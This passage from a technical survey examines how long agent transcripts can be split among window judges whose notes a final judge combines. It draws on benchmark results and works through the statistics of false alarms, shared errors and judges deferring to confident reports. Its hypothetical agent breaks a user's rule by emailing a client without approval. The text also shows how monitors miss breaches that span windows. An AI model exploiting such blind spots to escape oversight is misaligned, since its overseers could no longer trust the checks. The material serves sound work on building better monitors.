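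Later models show a different pattern on *Oolong* (2025), a benchmark of questions that require combining information from a whole input. On its synthetic tasks, GPT-5 scored 85.6 at 8,000 tokens, 61.2 at 64,000 and 46.4 at 128,000. Its extra loss less than doubled, from 0.33 to 0.61, when the input length doubled from 64,000 to 128,000 tokens. Extra loss also less than doubled for seven other models, including Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. These models still lose a great deal on long inputs, but their loss does not accelerate over this range.

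For a pass-or-fail verdict, the first assumption cannot hold for arbitrarily long transcripts. A judge that always gives each verdict a probability of one half has a loss of only $\ln 2$, or about 0.69, however long the transcript is. The proposition is therefore best read as describing a limited range of lengths.

The second assumption can hold even when the two-stage design fails most clean runs. Suppose each window judge raises a false alarm on 2% of clean windows, independently, and the reducer fails a run if any window judge does. The loss per window is constant, as the proposition requires, yet only 36% of clean runs with 50 windows would pass. The proposition only establishes which design deteriorates more slowly, and both may be useless at that length. Facts that span windows can break the assumption. If any pair of windows may hide a breach that the notes lose, the loss can grow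 faster than the number of windows, because 6 windows form 15 pairs and 50 windows form 1,225.

If newer models degrade more slowly with length, $T_0$ increases or disappears. If a single reader's loss is $cT^2$ and a split system's loss is $kT$, the two cross at $T = k/c$, so halving $c$ doubles the length at which splitting starts to help. If the single reader's loss is also linear, with a slope below $k$, they never cross. In *To Jev or Not to Jev*, GPT-5.6 stayed at 81% up to 64,000 tokens, which leaves little length-related loss for splitting to recover, though only 17 items were that long. *ATLAS* (2026) tested 26 models and found that those trained to reason before answering generally degraded less. Between its 128,000-token and million-token scopes, 11 of 15 reasoning models lost less than 25% of their overall score, while the models without that training lost between 19.8% and 60.5%.

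### Six tasks at 128,000 tokens

Xu and colleagues tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, Llama 3.2 with 3 billion and Qwen2.5 with 72 billion. Readers and aggregator always used the same model. The six tasks were:

- looking up the value for a key in a list of random pairs
- finding the number of a given rank in a list of random integers
- answering open questions about a text
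- answering questions with four options
- summarizing a book
- naming a character whose name has been masked in a dialogue script

The table compares reading all 128,000 tokens at once with splitting them into windows of 1,000 to 64,000 tokens. Each range runs from the worst to the best result across the seven window sizes.

| Task and measure | GPT-4o-mini, whole | GPT-4o-mini, split | Llama 70B, whole | Llama 70B, split |
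|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key lookup (accuracy) | 0.60 | 0.98–1.00 | 0.15 | 0.91–1.00 |
| Number of a given rank (accuracy) | 0.11 | 0.45–0.55 | 0.09 | 0.39–0.57 |
| Open questions (F1, word overlap with the answer) | 0.23 | 0.22–0.42 | 0.56 | 0.41–0.63 |
| Four-option questions (accuracy) | 0.31 | 0.33–0.48 | 0.23 | 0.15–0.46 |
| Summaries (ROUGE, word overlap with a reference) | 0.13 | 0.08–0.15 | 0.19 | 0.16–0.28 |
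| Masked character (accuracy) | 0.19 | 0.12–0.18 | 0.18 | 0.04–0.17 |

Splitting helps most with key lookup and the number task, where both models beat their own whole-input scores at every window size. On the number task they also beat GPT-4o, which scored 0.33 on the whole list. On open questions, the gain depends on window size. Llama beat its whole-input score only with 16,000-token windows, and fell well below it with windows of 1,000 or 64,000 tokens.

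Splitting never helped the models identify the masked character. The clues to who is speaking are in how the other characters talk to and about that person, often in scenes far apart. Llama's accuracy was 0.04 with windows of 1,000 tokens, 0.07 with 16,000 and 0.17 with 64,000, so it approached the whole-input score only as the windows grew. Splitting lowered GPT-4o-mini's accuracy much less. Even with the whole script, both models correctly named fewer than one character in five, so the experiment cannot show how much splitting would lower the accuracy of a model that does this task well.

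Overlapping windows did not solve the problem. Xu and colleagues tested Llama on four tasks, adding a 1,000-token overlap to windows of 4,000 and 16,000 tokens. Of the eight scores, two rose by 0.01, three fell and three stayed the same. The largest change was a fall from 0.63 to 0.54 on open questions. An overlap helps only with text near a cut, and in the office run three whole windows separate the email rule from the email that breaks it.

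The comparison also favors splitting by giving the split system more computation. With windows of 1,000 tokens, it generates 128 answers and a combined one, while the single reader generates one. Tran and Kiela attribute many reported gains from using several agents to such extra computation. When they gave one agent and several agents the same total reasoning budget, the single agent did as well or better at every budget except the smallest, which left too little room to reason. Their systems divided the reasoning, not the input, so their finding does not explain the large gains on the number task, but extra computation may account for some of the small ones.

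### Choosing a window size from a few samples

Small windows produce more notes and separate related facts, while large ones bring back the confusion that splitting is meant to remove. The best size varied by model and task but was usually between 4,000 and 32,000 tokens. To avoid testing every size on every document, Xu and colleagues tried each candidate size on a few random documents and kept the one with the highest average score.

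The test covered three models on open questions and summaries, making six cases. Three documents per window size were often too few to choose the best size. For Llama on open questions, they led to windows of 2,000 tokens and a score of 0.55, when windows of 16,000 would have given 0.63. Five documents per size led to the best available score in four cases and to within 0.01 of it in a fifth. The sixth case, Llama on summaries, took ten.

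Choosing a window size for judging takes more than five random transcripts, because a verdict is only right or wrong, whereas F1 and ROUGE give each document a graded score. If one run in a hundred contains a breach, five random transcripts will contain none 95% of the time, and the procedure will then select whichever window size produces the fewest alarms. A designer should deliberately sample faulty runs, along with a matching clean version of each. The parts of each fault should also be as far apart as they would be in real runs, or small windows will look safer than they are.

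### The planner

Readers need instructions that fit the aggregator's task, which may differ from the original question. Xu and colleagues had a model, called the planner, write the instructions for both the readers and the aggregator. In their example, the question asks for the second-smallest number in a long list. The planner tells each reader to return the two smallest numbers in its window, and tells the aggregator to pick the second-smallest of all the numbers it receives. One number per window would be too few, because the two smallest numbers in the list could be in the same window.

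| Window | Numbers | Smallest | Second-smallest | Two smallest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3, 5, 40 | 3 | 5 | 3, 5 |
| 2 | 12, 30, 41 | 12 | 30 | 12, 30 |
| 3 | 18, 22, 57 | 18 | 22 | 18, 22 |

The right answer is 5. If each reader returns its smallest number, the aggregator receives 3, 12 and 18 and answers 12. A better aggregator could not fix this, because it would receive the same three numbers if the 5 were a 35, and then 12 would be right.

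If each reader instead answers the original question for its own window, the aggregator receives 5, 30 and 22. Taking the second-smallest of these gives 22, which is wrong. The smallest is the right answer, 5, but only because the two smallest numbers in the input happen to be in the same window. If the 5 in the input were 35, the notes would be 35, 30 and 22, and the right answer, 12, would be missing.

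The two smallest numbers from each window always include the second-smallest number in the whole list, because only one number in the list is smaller than it.

On the number task and the four-option questions, the planner's instructions led to better scores than hand-written ones that told each reader to solve its own part. Xu and colleagues count this as a reduction in aggregator loss, but by their definitions part of it is a reduction in task loss, because returning two numbers instead of one changes the note format. This matters to designers because a stronger final judge would not have produced that part of the gain.

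The planner can also write poor instructions. One question in the paper asks how users will probably dress for a master's graduation and offers four options. The planner told each reader to focus on one option, which could leave out evidence for the other three. It told the aggregator to describe popular trends but not to choose an option.

For the office run, a planner could turn the question "Did the agent spend more than €500?" into the instruction "List every payment and its amount." The planner would have to read the user's rules before it could do the same for "Did the agent exceed its authority?", because that question doesn't specify what to collect.

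### Tests on newer models

*ChunkRank* (2026) gives the clearest recent example of task loss. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered questions either from a whole document or from pieces of 256 tokens, and a fixed rule kept the first non-empty answer from the pieces. On two sets of questions that need a single fact, the model scored almost the same with the whole document as with the pieces (35% and 36% on one set, 57% and 59% on the other). On questions that combine facts, it scored 55.1% with the whole document and 34.6% with the pieces. These documents averaged only about 1,300 tokens, which is short enough for a single reader to handle with little trouble, so the experiment doesn't show whether splitting helps on long inputs.

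*PARSER* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested inputs from 7,000 to 896,000 tokens. A lead model that never sees the document sends a query to readers with windows of 4,096 tokens. Each reader returns a quotation and a short answer, or "Unknown". The lead model then sends another query based on the replies so far, for up to 12 rounds. The table shows accuracy on the same 128 questions at every length. The questions come from HotpotQA and require combining facts from Wikipedia articles.

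| System | 28K | 112K | 224K | 896K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, whole document | 78.9% | 77.3% | 65.6% | 46.9% |
| Qwen3.5-9B as lead model, no extra training | 74.5% | 79.4% | 77.3% | 75.5% |
| Qwen3.5-9B as lead model, trained for the role | 87.2% | 86.5% | 86.7% | 85.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, whole document | 80.5% | 80.5% | 81.3% | 78.9% |

Without extra training, splitting overtakes the same model's whole-document reading at about 112,000 tokens, but it never overtakes DeepSeek-V4-Pro on these questions, as the argument about $T_0$ predicts for a better single reader. Training the lead model puts the split system ahead at every length, although the training questions came from the same dataset as the test questions. On a second dataset, not used in training, the trained system averaged 88.5% against DeepSeek's 88.2% and was ahead only at 224,000 tokens and above.

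The split system's accuracy barely changes from 28,000 to 896,000 tokens, so its loss here grows more slowly than linearly. Most windows contain no evidence, and their readers correctly return "Unknown". Window size still affects accuracy. In a version with 4-billion-parameter models, accuracy at 896,000 tokens was 85.4% with windows of 4,096 tokens, 79.2% with windows of 131,072 tokens, and 53.1% when one reader read the whole document.

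Unlike a two-stage judge, PARSER lets its lead model question the readers again. Li and colleagues argue that a single fixed query fails when a later clue can be recognized only once an earlier one is known. In the office run, a second round would let the final judge ask the judge of window 5 whether the agent emailed any client other than A.

Results with frontier models also depend on the task. In *LongHarness Bench* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol either read the input directly or used programs that let it inspect the text in steps. On 50 *Oolong* problems of 128,000 tokens, direct reading scored 64% and the programs scored 70% to 86%. On 50 questions from another benchmark, all five setups scored between 60% and 68%. On LongHarness Bench's own four tasks, every program did better than direct reading in some cases and worse in others.

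In *You don't need long context*, Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues (2026) let models search files and read short passages. On real documents averaging about 100,000 tokens per question, this raised Claude Opus 4.5's score from 65% to 84%, but GPT-5.6 Sol's only from 82% to 83%. On synthetic retrieval tasks of 256,000 and 500,000 tokens, GPT-5.6 Sol's recall rose from 65.5% to 96.4%. The model reads only the passages that match its searches, so this method suits these questions better than an open-ended check for misconduct.

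*Recursive Language Models Meet Uncertainty* (2026) also found that length mattered for recursive language models, which write code to divide a text and call themselves on the pieces. These models mostly scored below ordinary reading on shorter inputs. *Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026) reproduced the approach with DeepSeek v3.2 and Kimi K2. It helped on complex questions but did worse than ordinary reading on simple retrieval.

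### From answering questions to judging agents

None of these tasks involves judging an agent, but some resemble parts of that job. Adding up the payments in the office run is like the number task. Connecting the rule with the email is closer to the masked character task or to *ChunkRank*'s combined questions, where splitting made results worse. One transcript can require both, so a designer may want to use notes for adding up payments, and either a reading of the whole transcript or a second round of questions for connecting the rule with the email.

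A lookup task always has an answer somewhere in the text, but most transcripts that a monitor reads contain no breach, and a judge has to be right about those too. Accuracy on lookup tasks doesn't measure how often at least one of 50 window judges would raise a false alarm, or whether the final judge would dismiss it.

Xu and colleagues tested 2024 models, so their numbers are also a poor guide to the length at which splitting starts to help today. Length may not be the right measure, either. *Understanding LLM Performance Degradation in Multi-Instance Processing* (2026) had models process many items in one call and padded the items with irrelevant text. The padding had little effect, so length alone probably does not explain why performance falls as items are added. If the same holds for transcripts, a window with 200 short tool calls could be harder to judge than one with a single long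 file, and a designer should limit the number of actions per window as well as the number of tokens.

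## LLM×MapReduce: notes with evidence and a confidence score

The experiments on splitting measured whether notes contain enough to answer a question, but left open what the last model should do when two notes contradict each other. *LLM×MapReduce* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2024) described the fullest early design for this problem. Its system answers questions about long documents, and each note contains an answer, evidence and a confidence score. The conference version (Zhou, Li and colleagues, July 2025) has the same title, keeps the design and the main results, and adds the full prompts.

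### Map, collapse and reduce

The system needs no training. One model does all the work in three stages, with a different prompt for each. A program first fills each window with whole paragraphs, up to the length the model can handle. In the map stage, the model reads one window together with the question and fills in four fields:

- extracted information: the facts in this window that bear on the question
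- rationale: how the model gets from those facts to an answer, including any assumptions
- answer: the best answer from this window, or "NO INFORMATION"
- confidence score: a number out of 5 for how complete and reliable the information is

If the notes are too long to read together, the collapse stage merges them in groups until they fit. Each merged note has the same four fields. The reduce stage then reads the notes and writes a rationale and the final answer. The collapse and reduce prompts instruct the model to weigh notes by their confidence. A merged note gets a new score based partly on the old ones, so an inflated score from one window can persist through several merges.

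Zhou and colleagues designed these notes to fix weaknesses in two earlier systems. In LongAgent, a leader model collects an answer from one member model per window, groups the answers, and picks a random member from each group to settle the final answer. This can leave out the member with the best evidence. In Chain-of-Agents, a manager model writes the answer from a running summary, but updating it for a later window can overwrite an earlier clue.

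The conference version gives an example in which notes conflict over where one character, Giorgio, sends another, Cartwright, to look for a cut-up newspaper. Two notes give the answer as the garbage, with confidence scores of 3.5 and 4. A third mentions newspaper stands outside some hotels and gives the answer as "a newspaper stand", with a score of 1.5. The system correctly chooses the garbage. But the majority, the confidence scores and the quoted facts all favor that answer, so the example cannot show which of them decided it. It also doesn't test the difficult case for a judge, in which a single note is right and several confident ones are wrong.

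### One scale for every window

Separate calls to a model may apply a five-point scale differently, so that one gives a 5 where another would give a 3. To prevent this, every call receives the same scored examples. The examples are based on a short text about Jerry, who is 18, can swim and wants to be an athlete.

| Claim about Jerry | Score |
|---|---|
| He can swim | 5 |
| He will become an athlete | 3.5 |
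| He will become a swimming athlete | 3 |
| He is strong | 3 |
| He can play chess | 0 |
| He likes talking | 0 |

Claims that the text fully supports score high, inferences score in the middle, and claims unrelated to the text score low. Zhou and colleagues call this in-context confidence calibration because the scoring examples are in the prompt and the model does not change.

Calibration has a stricter meaning in statistics, where a model is calibrated if the statements it makes with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. The Jerry examples instead define a scale of how well a passage supports a claim, so the zero for chess means that the text does not mention chess, not that Jerry cannot play. Zhou and colleagues tested how the examples affect final answers, which does not show how often a claim rated 5 is true.

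### Results on InfiniteBench

The main test used nine tasks from InfiniteBench, a benchmark whose inputs average more than 100,000 tokens. All three splitting systems used Llama3-70B, which can handle only 8,000 tokens at a time. Qwen2-72B was tested both with LLM×MapReduce and on whole documents. The table shows results for six tasks and the average of all nine.

| Task | LongAgent, Llama3 | Chain-of-Agents, Llama3 | LLM×MapReduce, Llama3 | Whole document, Qwen2 | LLM×MapReduce, Qwen2 |
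|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key lookup | 74.60 | 1.80 | 98.89 | 29.00 | 98.80 |
| Open questions | 35.41 | 7.03 | 34.70 | 21.97 | 23.13 |
| Multiple choice | 69.00 | 27.51 | 82.10 | 81.66 | 83.84 |
| Masked character | 7.50 | 9.50 | 17.50 | 23.00 | 46.50 |
| Finding a bug in code | 24.11 | 18.27 | 62.94 | 45.43 | 54.82 |
| Finding a number in a list | 79.14 | 44.57 | 91.43 | 59.71 | 54.29 |
| Average of nine tasks | 53.81 | 15.97 | 68.66 | 54.74 | 65.97 |

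LLM×MapReduce with Llama3 averaged 68.66, ahead of GPT-4 reading whole documents (57.34) and well ahead of LongAgent and Chain-of-Agents. LongAgent did slightly better on open questions.

Only the Qwen2 columns compare splitting with a single reading by the same model. Splitting raised the average by 11 points, but more than two thirds of that gain came from key lookup, where the answer is always in one window. Open and multiple-choice questions improved by only about one and two points. Accuracy at identifying the masked character doubled, although Xu and colleagues found that splitting never helped with that kind of task. Notes with clues and reasons may preserve more of the information the task needs than bare answers do, but Llama3 scored only 17.5 with the same notes.

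Zhou and colleagues tested parts of the design by removing them from the Llama3 system. Without the shared scoring examples, scores fell by 1.4 to 4.8 points, depending on the group of tasks. When they also removed the notes' four fields, the average score on the English tasks fell from 39.18 to 25.93 and the score for finding a number fell from 90 to 56. The fields therefore mattered much more than the scoring examples, except on simple retrieval, where removing the fields made almost no difference.

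These are question-answering results from 2024 models, and none of the tasks requires a verdict on an agent. Later versions of the project moved further from judging. *LLM×MapReduce-V2* (2025) generates long articles from large collections of sources, and *LLM×MapReduce-V3* (Chao, Lin and colleagues, 2025) is an interactive system for writing surveys.

*ToM* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2025) keeps the four-field note, but arranges windows in a tree by topic and merges notes from the bottom up. On 100 multiple-choice questions about texts of about 184,000 tokens, GPT-4o scored 45% when given as much of the document as would fit, 72% with LongAgent and 85% with ToM. Guo and colleagues did not test LLM×MapReduce. Removing the confidence scores lowered accuracy on these questions from 85% to 78%, but the size of the drop is uncertain because the ablation is labeled DeepSeek-V3, while the 85% matches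 the main result for GPT-4o. With the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, ToM scored 80%, and Guo and colleagues suggest that long reasoning introduced errors that the merging steps passed upward.

### What a discarded window takes with it

If a window judge finds nothing in its window that helps answer the question, it writes "NO INFORMATION" and the later stages ignore that window. This keeps the notes short and works well for lookup, where most windows are irrelevant, but it works badly when a fact is split across windows, because each part may not help answer the question by itself.

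Suppose the question about the office run is whether the agent emailed a client without approval. Window 1 contains the rule against this but no email, so its judge could reasonably write "NO INFORMATION". The final judge would then learn of the email in window 5 but not of the rule. If two window judges each independently keep their half of a fact 80% of the time, both halves reach the final judge 64% of the time. For a fact in three parts, all three reach it 51% of the time.

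A designer can reduce this loss by letting the marker empty only the answer field. The extracted information would still go to the final judge, so the judge of window 1 could report the rule without deciding whether anyone broke it. Forty such notes of 100 tokens each would add 4,000 tokens. But the window judge would still have to recognize the rule as worth extracting.

### Confident because a window is missing

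Suppose the text about Jerry continues in a second window, where he injures his shoulder and can no longer swim. The judge of the first window still gives "Jerry can swim" a 5, which is correct according to the shared examples. It would give a lower score only if it had read the second window.

The same thing can happen with a false accusation. In a clean version of the office run, where the user approves the email to client B in window 4, the judge of window 5 could still report a breach. If both notes have a confidence of 5, the scores cannot settle the conflict.

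More examples in the prompt could lead a window judge to make narrower claims, such as "no approval in this window", but the judge still could not identify which of its claims the text in another window would contradict.

*Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) tested how models behave when the right answer is missing. The models read a passage from a court opinion that cites an earlier case, then chose which of five holdings, or legal conclusions, the citation referred to. They could also answer that none applied. In 1,670 of 5,314 items, Demir replaced the right holding with a similar one from another case. Six generative models picked a wrong holding in 38% to 86% of these items. The most cautious model, Jev, is a decision model that returns a probability for each fixed option instead of writing text. It picked a wrong holding in 30% of them, but it also rejected every option in 26% of the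 items that did contain the right one. A window judge may have a harder task, because its window may contain no sign that anything is missing.

Research on models' stated confidence gives mixed results. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) asked frontier models for probabilities on multiple-choice questions and scored them with the Brier score, the squared distance between the stated probabilities and the truth. Two models did better than the human tester. Larger models and more reasoning generally helped, but newer models were not always better calibrated. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) cites earlier findings that stated confidence is often too high or clustered on round numbers, but finds that the stated confidence of flagship models released after 2025 is more robust to changes in the prompt.

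Small models are much worse at rating their own confidence, which matters because a designer who needs 40 calls per transcript may want a cheap window judge. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right. If nearly every note has a 5, the scores cannot help the final judge choose between the notes.

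A designer can also compute confidence from the judge's written reasoning instead of asking the judge for a number. *VERDI* (Qi, Dantsev and Sun, 2026) splits that reasoning into separate checks, then measures whether the checks agree with the verdict, how clearly the claims pass or fail, and how well evidence supports them. With GPT-5.4-mini, a right verdict received a higher confidence than a wrong one in 66% to 80% of comparisons, where chance is 50%. The same method could be applied to window notes that include a rationale and quotations. It would detect a badly supported claim, but not a well-supported one that another window contradicts.

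### How much one flag is worth

False alarms add up over many windows, as in the earlier example with 50, and this limits how much a single flag can tell the final judge. Suppose a transcript has 40 windows. Each window judge raises a false alarm on 3% of clean windows, and if there is one bad window, its judge flags it 90% of the time. All errors are independent. The chance that a clean run gets at least one flag is

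$$1 - 0.97^{40} \approx 0.70$$

Now suppose that 5% of all runs contain a bad window and that the final judge sees exactly one flag. A clean run produces exactly one flag with probability

$$40 \times 0.03 \times 0.97^{39} \approx 0.366$$

A bad run can do so in two ways. Either its judge flags the bad window and the other 39 judges stay silent, or that judge misses it and one of the others raises a false alarm:

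$$0.9 \times 0.97^{39} + 0.1 \times 39 \times 0.03 \times 0.97^{38} \approx 0.311$$

By Bayes' rule, the probability that the run is bad is

$$\frac{0.05 \times 0.311}{0.05 \times 0.311 + 0.95 \times 0.366} \approx 0.043$$

The flag lowers the probability that the run is bad from 5% to 4.3%. Clean runs average 1.2 flags and bad runs about 2.1, so a single flag is slightly more typical of a clean run.

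These rates may be optimistic. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models check whether answers agree with a supplied source. GPT-6 Sol missed 5.9% of the bad answers and wrongly flagged 28.8% of the good ones. A decision model from Perplexity missed 31.5% and wrongly flagged 3.2%. With GPT-6 Sol's rates, a clean run of 40 windows would get between 11 and 12 flags on average. With the Perplexity model's rates, a single flag would again leave a probability of about 4.3%. The task differs from judging windows, so these figures only indicate the range. Liu and colleagues also found that both kinds of model gave overconfident probabilities, and that the GPT-6 models were more overconfident.

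A confidence score helps only if false flags get lower scores than true ones. If 95% of true flags and 90% of false ones get a 5, a score of 5 multiplies the odds that a flag is true by only 1.06. The final judge must therefore weigh the quoted evidence instead of the flag. If it reads the quotations and dismisses 90% of the false flags but only 5% of the true ones, a run with a single surviving flag has about a 28% chance of being bad, and only 11% of clean runs keep any flag. A surviving flag then justifies a closer look at the transcript, but not a fail.

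### When window judges make the same mistake

Window judges are usually the same model with the same prompt, so their errors are unlikely to be independent. Later judges also lack the same earlier context, so if the user gives a broad permission in window 1, every later judge that sees the agent use it may raise the same false alarm.

Suppose that a tenth of all runs contain something that misleads the window judges into flagging 21% of clean windows. In the other runs they flag 1% of clean windows, so the average false-alarm rate is still 3%. They still flag the bad window 90% of the time. The table shows the probability that a run is bad, starting from a prior of 5%.

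| Flags in the run | Independent errors | Errors concentrated in a tenth of runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| 1 | 4.3% | 11.0% |
| 2 | 7.8% | 19.3% |
| 3 | 11.0% | 22.7% |
| 5 | 16.8% | 3.6% |
| 8 | 24.2% | 4.8% |

When errors are concentrated, a few flags are more informative, because only 40% of clean runs get any flag, instead of 70%. Many flags are almost worthless as evidence, because five or more usually mean that the run is one of the misleading kind, and a clean run of that kind produces about eight. A final judge that treats each flag as further proof would be most confident in these runs, when it should be least confident.

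The same problem affects formulas that combine confidence scores. If two judges start from even odds and independently put the probability of a breach at 90%, each has odds of 9 to 1. Multiplying these gives 81 to 1, or nearly 99%. If the second judge only repeats the first one's mistake, the right figure is still 90% at most. *Confidence Composition for Multiagent Language Model Systems* (2026) tests a method that combines confidence in this way after two agents debate, and acknowledges that the debate makes their signals dependent. *CARE* (2026) warns that biases can compound when a system combines many model scores, and that correcting each judge separately does not address this.

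The final judge can handle shared mistakes better if it compares the reasons for the flags. Eight flags that all cite the same missing permission amount to a single claim, and one note from window 1 showing that the permission was granted can refute them all.

### How models settle conflicting reports

A final judge may not weigh evidence in this way. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) gave judges an agent's whole transcript and tools for checking its work, such as access to the database the agent had changed. They recorded each judge's verdict, then repeated the test with one added sentence saying that a domain expert had already reviewed the run and confidently reached the opposite verdict. This sentence overturned up to 40% of initially correct verdicts, depending on the judge and dataset.

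In tests with Claude Sonnet 4.6, a claim that an error was present influenced the judge much more than a request to check for one. "Definitely" had the most effect, followed by "likely" and then "might". Claims attributed to an expert had more effect than those attributed to an earlier model judge. Even a hedged remark from someone who had only skimmed the run reversed about one in ten correct verdicts. On four of the five datasets, a false report of failure overturned more correct verdicts than a false report of success.

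More investigation did not protect the stronger judges. In 67% to 75% of the harmful reversals by the two Claude judges, the judge checked the work, stated the right conclusion, and then adopted the expert's verdict anyway.

A final judge seems more vulnerable to misplaced deference than these judges, because it reads many earlier reviews and has no transcript to check them against. But it has to rely on the window notes, and most of them are true. Deference also sometimes helped in the experiment. The added sentence corrected Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 30% of the cases it had gotten wrong without it.

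Several instructions reduced harmful reversals, but each also reduced corrections. A warning that earlier reviews may be unreliable cut harmful reversals by Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 18% to 5%, and corrections from 30% to 12%. Requiring the judge to cite evidence for each criterion lowered harmful reversals only to 16%. An instruction to weigh the evidence may therefore achieve little if the judge can still see a confident verdict. A program could instead remove verdicts, confidence scores and words such as "definitely" from the notes before the final judge reads them, leaving the facts and quotations. Brown and colleagues found that a sentence naming a source without making a claim had about as much effect as a placebo of equal length, though they did not test notes on windows.

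In *Multi-Agent Systems are Mixtures of Experts* (2026), confident agents had more influence on others, and unsure agents were more likely to switch to the majority answer. Confident agents were also more competent, so following them was partly reasonable. There is less reason to follow a window judge that is confident because it hasn't seen another window.

In *Conformity Dynamics in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, Han, Tan and colleagues (2026) tested how much a central agent should rely on other agents. Six agents judged whether a news claim was true and sent the central agent their verdicts, confidence and reasons. A formula combined these verdicts, weighted by confidence, with the central agent's own. With GPT-4o, accuracy was 69% when the formula ignored the central agent's verdict, 77% when it used only that verdict, and 82% when that verdict counted as much as those of three equally confident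 peers. GPT-3.5 and Llama 3.3 showed the same pattern.

A final judge is in the weakest of these positions because it has no reading of its own to compare with the reports. The comparison is loose, since the seven agents judged the same claim, while window judges read different text. In a transcript with one breach, 39 notes may correctly report nothing wrong while the remaining one correctly reports the breach.

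Order and length can also influence a judge. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) lists position and siding with the majority among the known biases of model judges. *MTalk-Bench* (2025), which compares spoken dialogue systems, found that Gemini 2.5 Pro favored the response in the top position by 4.7%, while human judges showed little preference. Model judges also favored longer responses by 17.3%, compared with 12.9% for human judges. A note that explains an accusation is usually longer than one that reports an uneventful window, so the final judge may give false alarms more weight because of their length alone. Limiting the length of notes would reduce this effect. A designer can test for order effects by numbering the notes and running the final judge again with them in reverse.

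### Letting window judges read more: Tree of Agents

A system can let the window judges read more of the text instead of relying on the final judge to resolve conflicts. *Tree of Agents* (Yu, Xu et al., 2025) splits a document among five agents. Each agent writes down its evidence and an answer, reads the others' notes, and chooses which other windows to read. It then reads those windows in several orders, updating its answer as it goes, and abandons an order when the next window adds nothing useful. Each agent bases its final answer on its longest sequence of windows, and a majority vote determines the overall answer.

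The table shows accuracy on 100 multiple-choice questions from each of two datasets about novels, averaged over three runs. "Vote" means the agents read their own windows and vote without exchanging anything.

| System | DetectiveQA, Llama 3.1 8B | NovelQA, Llama 3.1 8B | DetectiveQA, DeepSeek-V3 | NovelQA, DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vote | 33.0% | 34.3% | 46.7% | 41.3% |
| Chain-of-Agents | 25.3% | 26.3% | 31.0% | 48.0% |
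| LongAgent | 48.7% | 37.3% | not tested | not tested |
| Tree of Agents | 54.3% | 45.0% | 57.3% | 47.3% |

Exchanging notes and reading more windows added 11 to 21 points over voting alone with the small model and 6 to 11 with DeepSeek-V3. Yu and colleagues did not test the two steps separately, so the notes may account for part of the gain. Chain-of-Agents was slightly ahead on NovelQA with DeepSeek-V3. With the small model, its accuracy on DetectiveQA rose from 25.3% to 45.0% when its windows grew from 4,000 to 16,000 tokens. Its very low average in the InfiniteBench test is therefore weak evidence about running summaries in general.

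One case from the paper shows how reading more can overturn a majority. When five agents were asked how three victims were related, three first answered C, one answered D and one answered A. A vote then would have returned C. The other four agents chose to read the window of the agent that had answered A, and all five then answered A. Their agreement is weaker evidence than five independent votes, because every answer now drew on the same window. Exchanging opinions without new text is riskier. When Han and colleagues let agents exchange verdicts over several rounds, denser connections made the agents agree faster but also made them more likely to settle confidently on a wrong answer.

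The extra reading also takes more model calls and tokens. On the 100 NovelQA questions with DeepSeek-V3, Tree of Agents made 2,534 calls and used 12.8 million tokens, compared with 2,287 calls and 10.2 million tokens for Chain-of-Agents. On DetectiveQA it used more than twice as many tokens. The NovelQA test would have taken about 3,600 calls if Tree of Agents didn't store earlier results and abandon unhelpful orders. The number of possible orders grows very quickly with the number of windows, so the full method is impractical for a transcript with 40 windows.

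In judging, a window judge may need to reread other windows only after it flags a breach. The judge of window 5 could see the other notes, request the windows that mention client B, and then confirm or withdraw its flag. At a false-alarm rate of 3% per window, a 40-window run with no breach would need 1.2 of these checks on average. This would remove many false alarms, but it would not find a breach in a window that no judge flagged.

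## Judging novels and court records: one reading against many

LLM×MapReduce and Tree of Agents answer questions whose answers are somewhere in the text, but no passage in a novel states how good the novel is. *What Matters in Evaluating Book-Length Stories?* (Yang and Jin, 2025) compares four ways for a language model to judge a novel's quality.

Yang and Jin's dataset, LongStoryEval, has 600 novels published between 2024 and January 2025. The novels average 121,000 tokens, and the longest has 397,000. They took each book's average rating from the book review site Goodreads and kept 150 books as a test set. They used only models whose training data ended before 2024, so no model could have seen the books or the reviews. The results therefore come from models that are now old, such as GPT-4o.

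### How closely a judge agrees with readers

Yang and Jin measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which compares two rankings one pair at a time. If readers and the judge both prefer the same book of a pair, the pair is concordant. If they prefer different books, it is discordant. With $C$ concordant and $D$ discordant pairs among $n$ books,

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{n(n-1)/2}$$

Identical rankings give a $\tau$ of 1, reversed rankings give −1, and random scores give 0 on average. Yang and Jin multiply $\tau$ by 100. If there are no ties, the judge agrees with readers on a fraction $(1+\tau)/2$ of the pairs, so a score of 15 means 57.5% agreement, compared with 50% for guessing.

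Chance has a large effect at this sample size. The standard deviation of $\tau$ for a judge that ranks at random is $\sqrt{2(2n+5)/(9n(n-1))}$, or about 5.5 points for 150 books. Such a judge would score above 5.5 about one time in six.

### The four procedures

Every procedure gives the model the book's title, genres and premise. The model reviews and scores eight aspects, such as plot and characters, and then the book overall.

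In the one-pass procedure, the model reads the whole book in a single call. This was possible only for books that fit in 128,000 tokens.

For averaging, the model scores each chapter separately, given a plot summary of the earlier ones, and the book's score is the mean. The chapter calls resemble window judges with a running summary, but a fixed rule replaces the final judge. A mean suits a question about overall quality but would work badly in a search for misconduct. If 29 windows of a transcript scored 80 and the window with the breach scored 0, the mean would still be about 77.

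In the updating method, the model reads the chapters in order. At each one, it receives a summary of the story so far and its earlier reviews and scores, which it revises. The evaluation after the last chapter is the verdict. One record contains both the evidence and the opinion, so there are no separate notes and no final judge.

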